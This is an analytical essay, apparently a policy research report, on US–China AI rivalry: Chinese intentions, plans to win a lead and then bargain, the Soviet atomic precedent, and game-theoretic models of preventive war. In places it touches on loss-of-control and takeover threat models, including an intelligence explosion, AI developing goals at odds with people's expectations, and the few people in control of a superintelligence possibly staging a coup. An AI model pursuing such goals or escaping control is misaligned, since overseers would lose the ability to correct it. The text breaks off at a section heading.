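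The hardest Chinese behaviour to interpret is companies' publication of their best models. It could mean that China does not expect a decisive advantage from AI, since a country that did would not give its AI away, but openness also suits a country that is behind. It wins foreign users, lets engineers around the world improve the models, and makes it harder for American companies to charge high prices. Victor Gao, vice-president of the Centre for China and Globalisation, a Beijing think tank, has said that open AI can help to challenge American dominance, according to *AI becomes the new arms race* (2026). These reasons would weaken if a Chinese developer took the lead, so whether it kept publishing would then be a much better test of intentions.

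### The evidence that China is racing

Chinese officials also speak of a race, though mostly one for scientific leadership and economic strength, which does not fit the view that the race is an American invention. Chen calls AI "a new arena for strategic rivalry among major powers" and quotes Xi on "seizing the initiative" in global competition. The five-year plan includes the instruction to "seize the commanding heights" of science and technology. Abiri, who teaches law at Peking University, finds arguments about the race in both countries, where they serve people who want fewer rules.

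Some Chinese companies go further. In September 2025 Eddie Wu, the chief executive of Alibaba, told a company conference that AGI was only a starting point and that superintelligence was the goal. jacquesthibs reports that the AI developer Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and that the chief AI scientist at the internet company Tencent calls recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". In recursive self-improvement, an AI system improves itself and then uses its new abilities to improve itself further, which is how an intelligence explosion would start. Even so, jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese companies believe in AGI more than in superintelligence.

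Cowhig's summary of the "AI+" programme lists automated research and engineering among its aims for science. This proves little about motives, because officials would include that aim whether they wanted faster drug discovery or AI that designs better AI. But it does mean that the government is paying for an ability that an intelligence explosion would need.

Chinese officials have also begun to discuss superintelligence more openly. In January 2026 the People's Daily, the Communist Party's main newspaper, published a conversation titled *为何全球关注超级人工智能* ("Why the world is paying attention to superintelligence") (Peng and Zeng, 2026). Zeng Yi, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, argued that safety should be the top priority. The state newspaper China Daily later published excerpts of his interview in English as *Superintelligence development: Better slow than sorry* (2026).

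In November, *Qiushi*, the party's journal of theory, published a stronger warning. According to jacquesthibs, the article described an "intelligence explosion" in which AI could develop goals at odds with what people expect and threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, called it the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative Chinese publication. The article did not propose slowing down, and some readers take it as the journal's opinion rather than a change of policy. The Chinese phrase for "intelligence explosion" is also vaguer than the English one, and some Chinese readers take it to mean only a "burst" of intelligence.

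People who trust China's intentions can point out that this article in the party journal *Qiushi* treats superintelligence as a danger, not a prize, while those who don't can answer that the party now takes the idea seriously. Rendall and colleagues think policymakers are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction for now, which would make preventive war less likely. This is less reassuring if Chinese leaders believe the *Qiushi* article.

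The evidence up to December 2026 supports a narrower version of Ó hÉigeartaigh's claim. No published Chinese plan proposes seeking lasting dominance through superintelligence, and the government devotes much of its scarce compute to everyday use. But leading Chinese companies want AI that improves itself, and the party's theorists discuss what it might lead to. Ó hÉigeartaigh's description of the race story as "almost entirely" American was fairer before Chinese executives began to tell a similar story.

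Rendall and colleagues add that China might start to race because Americans keep insisting that it already is, as the spiral model would predict. Such a spiral would be hard to detect afterwards, because those who had warned of a Chinese race would seem to have been right all along.

### How Chinese officials and scholars describe the United States

Chinese officials can make a simpler case about American intentions, since the United States openly restricts what China can buy. Chen's essay lists six dangers of AI, and the fourth is about these restrictions. *中国国家安全部部长：人工智能发展带来六大风险挑战* (2026) ("China's state security minister: AI development brings six major risks"), from the Chinese financial news site 金融界, summarises the list. Chen writes that "relevant countries" use their advantage in theory, models and compute to hold others back, in the name of "safeguarding national security". He mentions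 technology controls, monopolies on technical standards, closed software ecosystems and "entity lists", which name foreign organisations that companies may not supply without a licence.

Chen does not name the United States here, but no other country fits the description. Business Standard's *China intelligence chief warns AI could threaten political stability* (2026) reports that Xi made a related complaint in July, when he opposed stretching the idea of national security too far. On this view, the chip controls are a form of containment, and the United States is using security as an excuse to keep China poorer and weaker.

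American officials would justify restricting chip sales to China by saying that the chips could end up in Chinese weapons. The same chip can run a hospital's software or a military command system, and China's five-year plan promises to move civilian technology into the armed forces more smoothly. Restrictions meant only to slow down the Chinese army will therefore slow down Chinese hospitals too. Chinese officials see the effect on the hospitals and have to guess at the motive.

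The sale of H200 chips was a small test of the spiral model. If fear of the controls drives China's push for its own chips, an American concession should have weakened that push. But the five-year plan published a few months later still called for "independent, controllable" hardware. Either an ambitious or a cautious government would have kept that goal, because the sale had conditions, a later American president could stop it, and China needs years to build a chip industry. Neither side can learn much about the other's intentions from a concession that is so easy to reverse.

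Chinese writers can also quote American talk of dominance. Gao told a conference in Malaysia in September that "China will never allow any country in this world to achieve AI dominance". He accused the United States of "weaponising and militarising AI" and of building it into everything from drones to everyday software. He spoke as a think-tank scholar, and Chinese ministers usually speak more mildly in public, but his complaint resembles the five-year plan's warning about "hegemony".

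After Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of copying an American model, the state newspaper China Daily made a similar accusation against the United States in an editorial headlined *Washington's acute AI paradox: blame China but distill its models* (China Daily, 2026).

Chinese officials pay attention to American military operations as well as statements. The sixth danger Chen lists is a change in the nature of war. His example is the US and Israeli conflict with Iran, where AI combined intelligence, identified targets and helped commanders decide. He says AI is moving from a supporting role on the battlefield to a key one, and that whoever uses algorithms to see, judge and strike more precisely will hold the initiative. This is close to "whoever wins AI wins", applied to battles. A Chinese officer who agrees with Chen has a reason to want better military AI even if American leaders never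 mention dominance again.

American calls for caution can look unfriendly from Beijing too. On 12 September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote that AI was advancing faster than the safeguards and proposed coordination among companies, the United States and other democracies. As described, the proposal left China out. Chen's essay appeared a day later but did not mention the proposal, and Business Standard saw no sign that the timing was deliberate. Catherine Thorbecke's Straits Times column *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026) reports that China rejected that week's American warnings as "fearmongering". A suspicious reader in Beijing could see a slowdown agreed among democracies as a way for them to stay ahead while spending less.

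### The softer language of Chinese diplomats

Chinese diplomats sound much friendlier than Chen. Two weeks after his essay, Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, called dialogue with the United States "an important pathway for global AI for good and for all", according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI* (2026). He said China wanted a relationship of "strategic stability" with the United States. Xi told Trump that the two countries may compete but cooperate even more, according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026).

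Chinese diplomats stayed calm even about the American decision to rename AI "super intelligence". A foreign ministry spokesperson said that China "respects the U.S. formulation", according to *Beijing Respects U.S. Move to Rebrand Artificial Intelligence as 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). The change was only in vocabulary, and the ministry apparently treated it that way, though a suspicious government might have seen the new name as a declaration of intent.

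The change of tone between Chen and Guo is weak evidence of a change of mind. A security minister's job is to look for threats, while a diplomat's is to make a summit go well, and American officials differ in the same way. Chen was also writing for officials at home, while Guo was answering a foreign journalist. Chen's essay is therefore probably the better guide to how the Chinese state plans for the worst, and Guo's remarks to what it would like to agree on.

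### The party's fear for its own rule

Chen calls the spread of AI-made political rumours "cognitive warfare" and ranks it first, ahead of cyberattacks and spying. Its low cost makes it hard to stop. A government can find and silence a few hundred paid writers, but AI can produce millions of distinct messages that seem to come from real people.

His third danger is espionage, which he blames partly on careless Chinese users who send sensitive information abroad by entering it into foreign AI products. American officials who want the world to use American models may be thinking of sales and technical standards, but a Chinese security official also sees each foreign model as a possible leak and a source of unapproved ideas.

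In *La grande peur de Xi face à l'IA*, Puel (2026) describes China's AI race as inseparable from the need to preserve the party's control. Lonergan notes that Chinese leaders see AI as a risk to the regime and the party as well as to international security. This helps explain why Chinese and American fears differ. Thorbecke writes that Beijing worries less about rogue machines than about people using AI to tear society apart.

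The party's concern for its own rule gives Chinese leaders a reason not to race blindly, because an AI system that nobody can control would threaten the party before it threatened the US government. *Qiushi*'s warning is consistent with this, as is the Chinese statement after the September summit that "AI must be kept under human control". But in China "control" also covers what an AI system may say about politics, so the two governments can agree on that statement and mean different things by it.

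It also makes China harder to reassure. Even if the United States promised never to attack Chinese nuclear forces, the party would still fear American software and ideas. Some American writing adds to this fear. According to Rendall and colleagues, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, seemed to assume in a widely read 2024 essay that a United States with superintelligence could intimidate China, or disarm it and overthrow its government. Aschenbrenner held no office, but a Chinese analyst still has to ask how many American officials agree with him.

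### Behaviour, rhetoric and secrecy

China's belief that the United States wants to slow it down is based on American actions, and American officials do not deny that aim. Its belief that the United States wants lasting supremacy relies more on rhetoric, although some of that rhetoric is official policy. Selling H200 chips to China and setting up a channel for AI incidents fit poorly with a settled plan to subdue it.

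Some American beliefs about China are likewise better supported than others. China's military modernisation, its subsidies and its drive for independence from foreign suppliers are visible in plans and factories. The belief that its government is racing to superintelligence rests on a few phrases in long documents and on what company executives say. Rendall and colleagues believe it is not racing because they have seen no evidence of a race, though they limit this claim to what has been seen "in public".

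Each side may also mistake statements by the other country's companies for government policy. Jervis observed that people tend to see another government's actions as more centralised and planned than they are. Chinese leaders steer their own companies, so they may assume that American leaders stand behind whatever Zuckerberg or Amodei writes. Americans may mistake Zhipu's ambitions for Xi's. Companies in both countries have their own reasons to talk about superintelligence, including the need to attract investors and engineers.

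The United States is more open than China, so each government's analysts face a different problem. Americans argue in public, and their newspapers print leaks from inside the laboratories, so a Chinese analyst must work out which of thousands of alarming statements matter. Chinese officials publish less and clear it more carefully. China's record of the November meeting between Xi and Trump, for instance, was short and added little to what the Americans had said. American analysts therefore have less to go on, and the absence of a public Chinese plan for superintelligence is weak evidence that no plan exists.

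China's supply of advanced chips puts some limit on the size of any AI project it could hide. A secret project on the scale of the leading American laboratories would use a large share of those chips, and other Chinese developers would notice the shortage. Outsiders would still struggle to tell what the chips were being used for. James Andrew Lewis, who has negotiated with Chinese officials, said in Washington in October that the data needed for arms control talks on AI do not yet exist and that the two sides disagree about what the risks are.

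The hardest facts to discover are about plans that nobody has had to carry out yet. American leaders may not know what they would do with a model that put them years ahead, and Xi may not know either. Trump went from "whoever wins AI wins" to "joint guardrails" in about two months. Even a spy who had read every document in the White House that September would have had trouble predicting the change.

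## Would China accept American supremacy in AI?

Some influential people in American AI want the United States to build a large lead and then offer China a settlement. They expect Chinese leaders to accept because China would have no better option by then. China's decision would depend on how large the lead became, what China had done in the meantime and whether its leaders trusted an American promise.

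### The plan to lead first and bargain afterwards

Leopold Aschenbrenner set out the plan in June 2024 in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness*. He believes that a country with superintelligence would dominate every country without it, so he wants the United States and its democratic allies to get there first, ideally by about two years. They could then use part of the lead for safety, for example by pausing for six months in the middle of an intelligence explosion. He thinks they would be too afraid of China to slow down if their lead were only two months.

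Under Aschenbrenner's plan, once it was clear that the United States would win, it would promise not to interfere in China's affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence. In return, China would accept safety rules and limits on the spread of dangerous AI. He bases this on nuclear policy, under which the United States offered other countries help with nuclear power if they agreed not to build bombs. He thinks an earlier treaty would fail because a secret crash programme in AI might bring complete dominance within months. By contrast, a government that cheated on an arms treaty in the 1980s gained little, because both superpowers kept thousands of warheads.

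Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed something similar in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) quotes him as wanting democracies to achieve "robust military superiority" and hoping for an "eternal 1991", a reference to the year the Soviet Union broke up. *Amodei's AI Plan To Democratize China* (Corr, 2025) explains that autocracies would receive some of the benefits of AI in exchange for not attacking democracies. The physicist Max Tegmark, who opposes the strategy, reports in *The AGI Entente Delusion* that Amodei calls it the "entente", while others privately call it "hegemony" or "crush China".

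This plan can work only if the United States can win a large lead and China fails to stop that lead from growing. Chinese leaders must then prefer the American terms to further resistance, and Washington must honor those terms.

### Is a lead of one or two years attainable?

Released Chinese models are four to nine months behind American ones, well short of Aschenbrenner's two years. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper, argues that a lead of 12 to 24 months is possible by 2028 if the American government acts quickly. It cites one analysis in which Huawei produces only 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027, and another in which stricter controls give the United States about 11 times as much compute as China's AI developers. Anthropic expects the lead in chips to become a lasting lead in models, because more compute allows more experiments, which lead to better algorithms.

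Anthropic would profit if its Chinese competitors had fewer chips. The United States has had far more compute for years without getting a year ahead of China, which Anthropic attributes to Chinese developers smuggling in chips, renting American ones in data centres abroad and copying American models through distillation. There is some evidence for this. For example, American prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China.

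If Anthropic is right, the lead depends heavily on American policy, which has been inconsistent. The House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 in January 2026 to restrict Chinese access to chips in foreign data centres, but by May the Senate had not passed the bill. The Trump administration had meanwhile agreed to the sale of H200 chips to China.

Any lead based on chips would also be temporary. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei argues that withholding chips from China would give democracies a "buffer" in which to build AI more carefully. But he doubts the buffer could last more than a few years, because China will eventually make its own chips.

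### Why China might not let the lead grow

Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue that the reason for racing to build superintelligence also makes the race dangerous. For the sake of argument, they accept two beliefs behind racing: that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this and care most about their own survival. On these assumptions, China would see an American project as a threat to its existence and try to stop it.

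Katzke and Futerman describe a dilemma for the United States. Chinese spies could erase its lead by stealing the research, but preventing the theft would give China a stronger reason to use force. Moving the whole project to a few guarded sites would also make it easier to destroy in a single attack.

They see three ways in which the United States could avoid this dilemma, each with a problem. China might not realise how important superintelligence is, but then the United States would have no rival to race against. The United States might hide its progress, but its electricity use, construction, supply chains and researchers' movements would probably reveal it. Or China might hold back because it thought it could win the race itself. The contest would then have to be very close, and the United States would have no lead time to use for safety.

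This argument is strong against anyone who believes that the winner takes all. It has less force against someone who wants a lead because leads are generally useful, and Katzke and Futerman accept that a country can seek a general technological advantage without racing to superintelligence. Their argument also makes little allowance for a government that understands the danger too late. Aschenbrenner expects Chinese leaders to "wake up" to AGI, and if they did so only once they were two years behind, their options would be worse. Such a late awakening looked more likely in 2024 than it does now that the party's journal has published a warning about an intelligence explosion.

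Aschenbrenner recognises part of the problem. He expects all sides to be strongly tempted to disable a rival's data centres before the rival gains a permanent lead, and he wants to offer China a deal partly to prevent "last-ditch" sabotage. But the offer would be very hard to time. If Washington made it early, Chinese leaders might still hope to catch up. If Washington waited until its victory was obvious, they would have seen defeat coming and might already have resorted to sabotage.

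Katzke and Futerman conclude that both countries would be better off if neither built superintelligence, and that each would hold back if it trusted the other to. They also show how distrust could lead even a cautious government to race. For example, American leaders might see a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence they build, and a 20% chance that China will build one if they don't. If they feared both outcomes equally, they would go ahead, and so would Chinese leaders who made the same estimates about the United States.

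### What China could do short of war

A RAND paper catalogued in Spanish as *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general* classifies how a state losing the AI race might respond, concentrating on preventive action against the rival's AI projects. Drawing on earlier shifts of power and the spread of nuclear weapons, it concludes that uncertainty about AGI could have opposite effects on leaders. Fear of the unknown might make them want to act, but they might also avoid great risks while they could not tell how large or how close the danger was. This uncertainty favours cheaper and more reversible responses, several of which China already uses.

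One option for China is to catch up by building its own industry. In September 2025 the Financial Times reported that China's internet regulator had told the country's largest technology companies to stop buying an Nvidia chip designed for the Chinese market. The order shows that the government is not content to depend on American technology. China is good at large construction projects. Aschenbrenner notes that in a decade it added about as much electricity capacity as the United States has in total. Its weakness is in chips, where Huawei's output is tiny compared with Nvidia's.

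China can also copy or steal. Aschenbrenner fears this most, because he thinks a spy could explain the key ideas behind a better algorithm in an hour's phone call. A follower also avoids the leader's mistakes. Karl Mueller, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, suggests that Chinese leaders might be content to let the Americans reach AGI first. As a "fast follower", China would collect the results through espionage and try to make better use of them. An attack on American laboratories would then destroy the research China was hoping to copy.

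China could make up for weaker models by using AI better. In the scenario that Anthropic wants to avoid, Chinese models are slightly worse than American ones in 2028, but China adopts them faster in its economy and armed forces, and the balance of power shifts in its favour. The targets in China's "AI+" programme fit this strategy. It works as long as the models are fairly close, but better use would not help much against a rival whose AI was decades ahead.

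China's strongest means of pressure is its control of rare earths, metals used in motors, missiles and chipmaking equipment. China refines about 90% of the world's supply. In April 2025, after Trump raised tariffs, it began to require licences for exports of seven of these metals and the magnets made from them, and some foreign carmakers soon had to stop production lines. China announced much wider controls in October. Within weeks Trump and Xi agreed a truce. China suspended the new controls for a year, and the United States cut a tariff and suspended a rule that would have extended its export blacklist to subsidiaries of companies already on it.

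Rare earths therefore gave China a way to weaken the restrictions that an American lead depends on. This leverage will not last forever, because other countries can open their own mines and refineries, though that takes years. Such pressure is most useful early, while the American lead is still small.

China can also bargain before it has lost the AI race. It has shown little interest in agreements that would make its inferiority permanent. When the first Trump administration invited it to join nuclear arms talks with Russia, Fu Cong, then the foreign ministry's head of arms control, replied in July 2020 that China would be happy to take part if the United States first cut its arsenal to China's level. By contrast, China agreed in November 2026 to discuss "joint guardrails" for AI, when its models were only months behind American ones.

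### Would the American terms be better than resistance?

Aschenbrenner writes that Chinese leaders would know "their only option is to come to the table". Even if this were true at the end of the race, it would give them no reason to stop competing earlier.

Suppose China's leaders value full independence at 1, American domination at 0 and a deal that Washington honours at *a*. If the chance that Washington honours the deal is *h*, accepting it is worth *ha*. China could instead compete first, and accept the deal only if it fails to stay close enough to keep its independence. If its chance of staying close enough is *q*, competing first is worth *q* + (1 − *q*)*ha*, which is never less than *ha*. For example, if *a* is 0.8, *h* is 60% and *q* is 30%, accepting the deal immediately is worth 0.48 and competing first is worth about 0.64.

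This leaves out the money China would spend and the risk of an accident or a war. The result could also change if Washington threatened to withdraw its offer, but that threat would be hard to believe because the United States would still want a settlement to avoid a desperate attack. China would therefore do best to compete until the last moment, which would shrink the lead the American plan depends on.

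The value of *h* may also be low. If a United States with superintelligence promised to leave China alone, China could not punish it for breaking the promise. Political scientists call this a commitment problem, in which a bargain fails because the side that will be stronger later cannot bind itself to keep it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, think preventive war is especially plausible if the leading country cannot credibly promise not to dominate the others.

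Recent history would not reassure a Chinese official. Libya gave up its nuclear weapons programme in 2003 in return for better relations with the West, and eight years later NATO aircraft helped rebels overthrow its leader, Muammar Gaddafi. The United States signed a nuclear agreement with Iran in 2015 and left it in 2018 under a new president, although international inspectors had found that Iran was keeping to the agreement's limits.

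Some of what supporters of American leadership have written also makes the offer harder to believe. Amodei suggests that people may be unable to accept autocracy once powerful AI exists. He also wants democracies to use their intelligence services to "disrupt and degrade autocracies from the inside". According to Corr, the 2024 plan would go beyond peace, with AI defeating Chinese censorship until the Chinese people brought about democratic reform themselves. Many readers would welcome that outcome, but the Communist Party would be giving up its own rule, and it sees 1991 as the year Soviet communists lost their country.

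China also couldn't be sure that the president who signed an agreement would be the one deciding whether to keep it. Katzke and Futerman point out that the few people in control of a superintelligence would also have enormous power at home, and might be able to carry out a coup.

Rendall and colleagues mention that AGI itself might offer a remedy by letting countries make binding commitments. For example, an AI system might monitor both sides' data centres and report violations. But China would have to trust that system, which the Americans would have built under Aschenbrenner's plan.

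### The Soviet response to the American atomic monopoly

The United States has led a race for a new weapon before. It was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949, and during that time it offered the Soviet Union a settlement.

Bernard Baruch, the American delegate, presented the offer to the United Nations in June 1946. An international authority would own or manage every dangerous stage of atomic work, from uranium mines to reactors, and help countries use atomic energy peacefully. Countries that broke the rules would face punishment, and no permanent member of the Security Council could veto it. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had, but only after the control system was working.

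The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, replied five days later by proposing the reverse order, in which governments would ban and destroy atomic weapons before discussing control. He also insisted on keeping the veto. In December the UN's atomic energy commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not go ahead without Soviet consent. It would have required Soviet leaders to open their country to inspectors and give up their own bomb project while the Americans still had both bombs and the knowledge to make more.

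Stalin had already chosen to catch up. In August 1945, two weeks after the bombing of Hiroshima, he put his security chief, Lavrentiy Beria, in charge of a crash programme to build a bomb, and he funded it lavishly even though the war had ruined the country. Spies inside the Manhattan Project supplied the design of the American plutonium bomb, and Soviet scientists tested a close copy on 29 August 1949. American intelligence had thought the most likely date for a first Soviet test was 1953.

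The historian David Holloway argues in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) that Stalin expected the Americans to use their nuclear monopoly to extract concessions and took care not to appear frightened. Stalin rejected American economic aid under the Marshall Plan in 1947 and made his Eastern European allies do the same. In 1948 he blockaded West Berlin. His large army in Europe gave him some protection in the meantime, since the Americans had only about nine bombs in 1946 and 50 in 1948.

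Stalin's rejection of the Baruch Plan is poor evidence that a rival will accept terms once it is clearly behind. He refused even though Baruch offered to give up the American bombs eventually, whereas Aschenbrenner would let the United States keep its superintelligence. Shared benefits did not tempt Stalin because they came with foreign influence. The Soviet Union also stole secrets from the Manhattan Project despite its wartime secrecy, which suggests that a large AI project would struggle to protect its own.

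But Stalin had good reason to think he could catch up. Bombs could not be used to design better bombs, so the American lead did not compound, and for several years the American arsenal was too small to guarantee victory over the Soviet Union. An intelligence explosion might leave China much less time. The Soviet case is also somewhat reassuring, since Stalin competed, spied and applied pressure without attacking the United States.

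### The case for acceptance

China's nuclear history is the best evidence that it might accept American superiority in AI. It tested its first atomic bomb in 1964 and then, for more than half a century, kept at most a few hundred warheads against thousands of American ones. Its leaders tolerated this inferiority for decades, apparently because they thought the ability to destroy a few cities in return was enough. They have expanded the arsenal quickly in recent years.

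James Fearon argues that nuclear deterrence would survive even a very large lead in AI. If Chinese leaders agree with him, they could accept falling behind in AI without fearing for their survival. Dario Amodei is not convinced. He doubts that a government would use nuclear weapons against a swarm of drones, and he worries that an attacker could take over a country gradually through surveillance and propaganda, leaving no obvious moment to retaliate.

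Chinese leaders might also tolerate a lead that looked temporary. For years they have seen the gap remain a matter of months, and they may expect theft, adoption and Chinese-made chips to close it. Mueller adds that they might doubt whether Washington could control and use an AGI built by a private laboratory. If they continued to see AI mainly as a tool for industry, they would not regard second place as a threat to the state.

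*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* quotes supporters of deterrence by sabotage, who predict the opposite, that "states will not sit by quietly" if a rival pursues a monopoly. The two views are compatible because they concern different kinds of lead. China would probably tolerate a lead that left its nuclear deterrent and political system intact, as it has for years. It has much less reason to accept the complete dominance that Aschenbrenner describes. Chinese leaders who felt safe enough to tolerate an American lead would also have little reason to sign the American terms.

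## When would fear of falling behind lead a state to attack?

Preventive war is puzzling because fighting destroys things that both sides want. The LessWrong essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* gives the example of Strongland, which has an 80% chance of beating Weakville in a war. Both would do better by splitting whatever is in dispute roughly 80 to 20, because neither would lose soldiers or cities. The essay still argues, based on a theory James Fearon published in 1995, that there is a significant risk of war before any country builds superintelligence.

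### Promises that nobody can enforce

Fearon, in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, showed that two governments can go to war even if each knows exactly how strong the other is and what the other wants. If one of them is growing stronger, it will be able to demand more later, and no court or police force can hold it to a promise not to. The declining state would accept a generous deal that was sure to last, but since it can't get one, it may fight while its chances are still good.

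In Fearon's account, a declining state attacks because it "fears the peace it will have to accept" once its rival is stronger, even if it does not expect an invasion. A United States with far better AI might never bomb China, but it could press its demands on trade, technology or Taiwan, and China would have to give way more often.

Fearon's main example is 1914. German leaders expected Russia's army to keep growing, and they feared that a stronger Russia would push harder in the Balkans and break up Austria-Hungary, their ally. Russia might have wished to promise restraint, but the promise was so clearly unenforceable that there was no point in making it. Fearon thinks this fear made German leaders much more willing to risk a war, but that it didn't cause the war by itself, since they seem to have hoped at first that Russia would back down.

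*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) applies the problem to an American lead in AI. Washington could stake money or its reputation on a promise to leave China alone, but a sum that looks enormous today might be trivial to a country that AI had made much richer. American leaders could also be sincere now and change their minds once they had the power to dominate.

More openness would not solve this. Inspections and hotlines help when governments misjudge each other, but an inspection could also confirm that the rival is pulling ahead. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, points out that in 1939 Britain became more willing to fight as it grew surer of what Hitler wanted. Fearon suggests instead that the rising state give away some of its new strength to avoid an attack. In AI, that would mean sharing models or selling chips.

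### A worked example

In this example, which uses illustrative numbers, two countries dispute something worth 1 in every period. The declining country would win half of it on average by fighting now, but only a fifth by fighting after its rival's breakthrough in AI. War would reduce its income by 0.1 in every period from then on. It values each period at 0.9 times the one before, so an income of 1 in every period is worth 1/(1 − 0.9), or 10, in total.

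Fighting now is therefore worth (0.5 − 0.1)/0.1 = 4.

If the country keeps the peace, its rival can offer it at most everything in the first period, which is worth 1. After the breakthrough, the rival can cut the country's payoff to what it would get by fighting then, 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1 a period. Peace is therefore worth at most 1 + 0.9(0.1)/0.1 = 1.9. The country attacks because attacking immediately is worth more.

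The result holds even if the rival keeps none of the gains from peace. Suppose war would also reduce the rival's payoff by 0.1 a period, and the declining country negotiated to keep everything the two saved by not fighting. It would then get 0.3 a period after the breakthrough. Peace would be worth 3.7, which is still less than 4.

Powell's general rule is that bargaining fails when power shifts by more than a war would destroy. In the example, the whole dispute is worth 10 and fighting now is worth 4 to each side, so war destroys 2. If the first period is peaceful, the rival can later secure 7 by fighting, which is worth 6.3 after discounting. Waiting therefore improves the rival's position by 2.3, more than war would destroy, and the rival cannot credibly promise enough to compensate the other state.

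If states are very patient and war destroys a fraction *d* of the prize, the declining state attacks when its rival's chance of winning is about to rise by more than *d*/(1 − *d*). When war destroys a tenth of the prize, a rise of about 11 percentage points is enough. When war destroys half, the rise would have to exceed 100 points, which is impossible.

Nuclear weapons therefore make a large difference to the decision to attack. If the threat of nuclear retaliation raises the cost of war in the example to 0.5 a period, fighting is worth (0.5 − 0.5)/0.1 = 0, while peace is worth at least 1. The decision changes at a cost of 0.4. Retaliation does not have to be certain to have this effect. If a nuclear war would cost the country 10 a period, ten times the value of the whole dispute, a 3% chance of one is enough to raise the expected cost to 0.4.

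But the example assumes that the worst possible peace is worth 0. A government that expects a superintelligent rival to overthrow it may consider that peace nearly as bad as a nuclear war, in which case the threat of retaliation deters it much less. Patell and Guest warn that a government might accept the risk of nuclear war to avoid being overthrown.

### What raises the odds of an attack?

In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND working paper, Burdette and Demelash (2025) turned the theory into a framework and applied it to three scenarios. Clark (2025), a co-founder of Anthropic, writes in his newsletter *Import AI 430* that the framework has four variables: the expected shift in the balance of power, how well an attack would work, what the attacker would lose, and whether leaders see conflict with the rival as inevitable. Burdette and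 Demelash concluded that the probability of war is low in absolute terms.

The shift in power is the hardest factor to judge for AGI because experts disagree widely about what AGI would do. Burdette and Demelash think an attack is most likely if leaders expect AGI to bring "explosive growth and decisive military advantages", especially if they also expect the change to be fast and the first country's lead to last. If AI instead spreads slowly through factories and armies, a country that is behind has time to catch up and less reason to panic. Chinese models currently trail American ones by months and no intelligence explosion has been measured, so the shift either government can observe is modest.

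An attack would also have to work. Bombing a data centre destroys chips, but the engineers still know how to train the model and may have copies of it elsewhere. The victim could rebuild, and the delay might be shorter than the time the attacker's own project needed. Burdette and Demelash recommend building "dispersed, hardened, and redundant data centers" to make such attacks even less useful.

The downsides of attacking depend heavily on the method. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from "ostensibly harmless activity", which is how training a model looks from outside. But Karl Mueller, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, points out that some ways of attacking AI projects have very small downsides. If the downsides are small enough, a government may try an attack even when it will probably fail. The downsides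 of war are therefore a poor guide to the chance of a cyberattack that its victim can't trace.

The last variable is whether leaders think they will have to fight the rival anyway, or face intolerable demands once it is stronger. If they do, peace now only postpones the war or the demands. The United States and China have not fought each other since the Korean War, and their leaders still meet and trade concessions, so neither seems to regard war as inevitable. A leader who came to believe that the other side was set on destroying his government would see much less reason to wait.

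Burdette and Demelash's most surprising finding is that a state would be more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. This fits Fearon's theory, because a country with a monopoly begins to decline relative to its rival as soon as the rival starts to catch up. The country would also know by then what AGI could do, whereas a government trying to prevent a monopoly would be risking war on the basis of a forecast. If AGI had given the country better weapons or defences, it would also face smaller losses from attacking. The period after an American victory in the race might therefore be more dangerous than the race itself, with the United States as the more likely attacker.

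Other writers see more danger. Patell and Guest place the RAND researchers Burdette and Demelash at the low end of the range of opinion and the proposal for mutual assured AI malfunction at the high end. The two partly address different questions, because the proposal is mainly about sabotage, which can be frequent without leading to war. Burdette and Demelash have the better case on war between nuclear powers. *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, the later version of their paper, reaches the same conclusion as the earlier one.

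### Why beliefs matter more than the truth

A government has to decide whether to launch a preventive attack before anyone knows whether the danger is real. In the worked example, the fall from a half to a fifth is a leader's forecast. A leader who expected a fall only to 45% after the breakthrough would value peace at 4.15 and not attack. So two leaders with the same army and intelligence reports could make opposite decisions if only one of them believed in an intelligence explosion. Mueller therefore thinks the actual pace of AI matters less for stability than what decision-makers expect from it.

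The 2003 invasion of Iraq shows that a government can go to war over a mistaken belief. The United States invaded largely to stop weapons programmes that, as its own inspectors later found, Iraq had already ended. AI would be harder to judge than Iraq's weapons were, because inspectors in Iraq knew what physical evidence to look for, such as chemical shells.

This creates a dilemma for people who think AI will be extremely powerful, because, as Clark observes, politicians need to know what may be coming, but convincing them could also make an attack more likely. The idea can hardly be kept quiet in 2026, when the heads of AI companies discuss superintelligence in public and the Chinese Communist Party's journal has written about an intelligence explosion. Rendall and colleagues think war would be especially likely if it were evident that a rival's best systems were undergoing an intelligence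 explosion. They compare this with the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when the United States accepted some risk of nuclear war to get Soviet missiles out of Cuba.

Doubt can also make a state less likely to attack. Patell and Guest note that Chinese leaders would have to believe three things to attack out of fear of American dominance: that AI can produce a decisive advantage, that the United States is on course to get it, and that it would use it to threaten China's survival. If the leaders gave the first a 50% chance, and each of the others a 50% chance assuming the earlier ones were true, the chance of all three would be only 12.5%.

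Doubt about who controls a technology may add to fear. AlphaGo, a program from Google-owned DeepMind, beat the best human players of the board game Go. Chinese military researchers treated this as a sign of American state power, according to a study that Patell and Guest quote.

### The nuclear precedents

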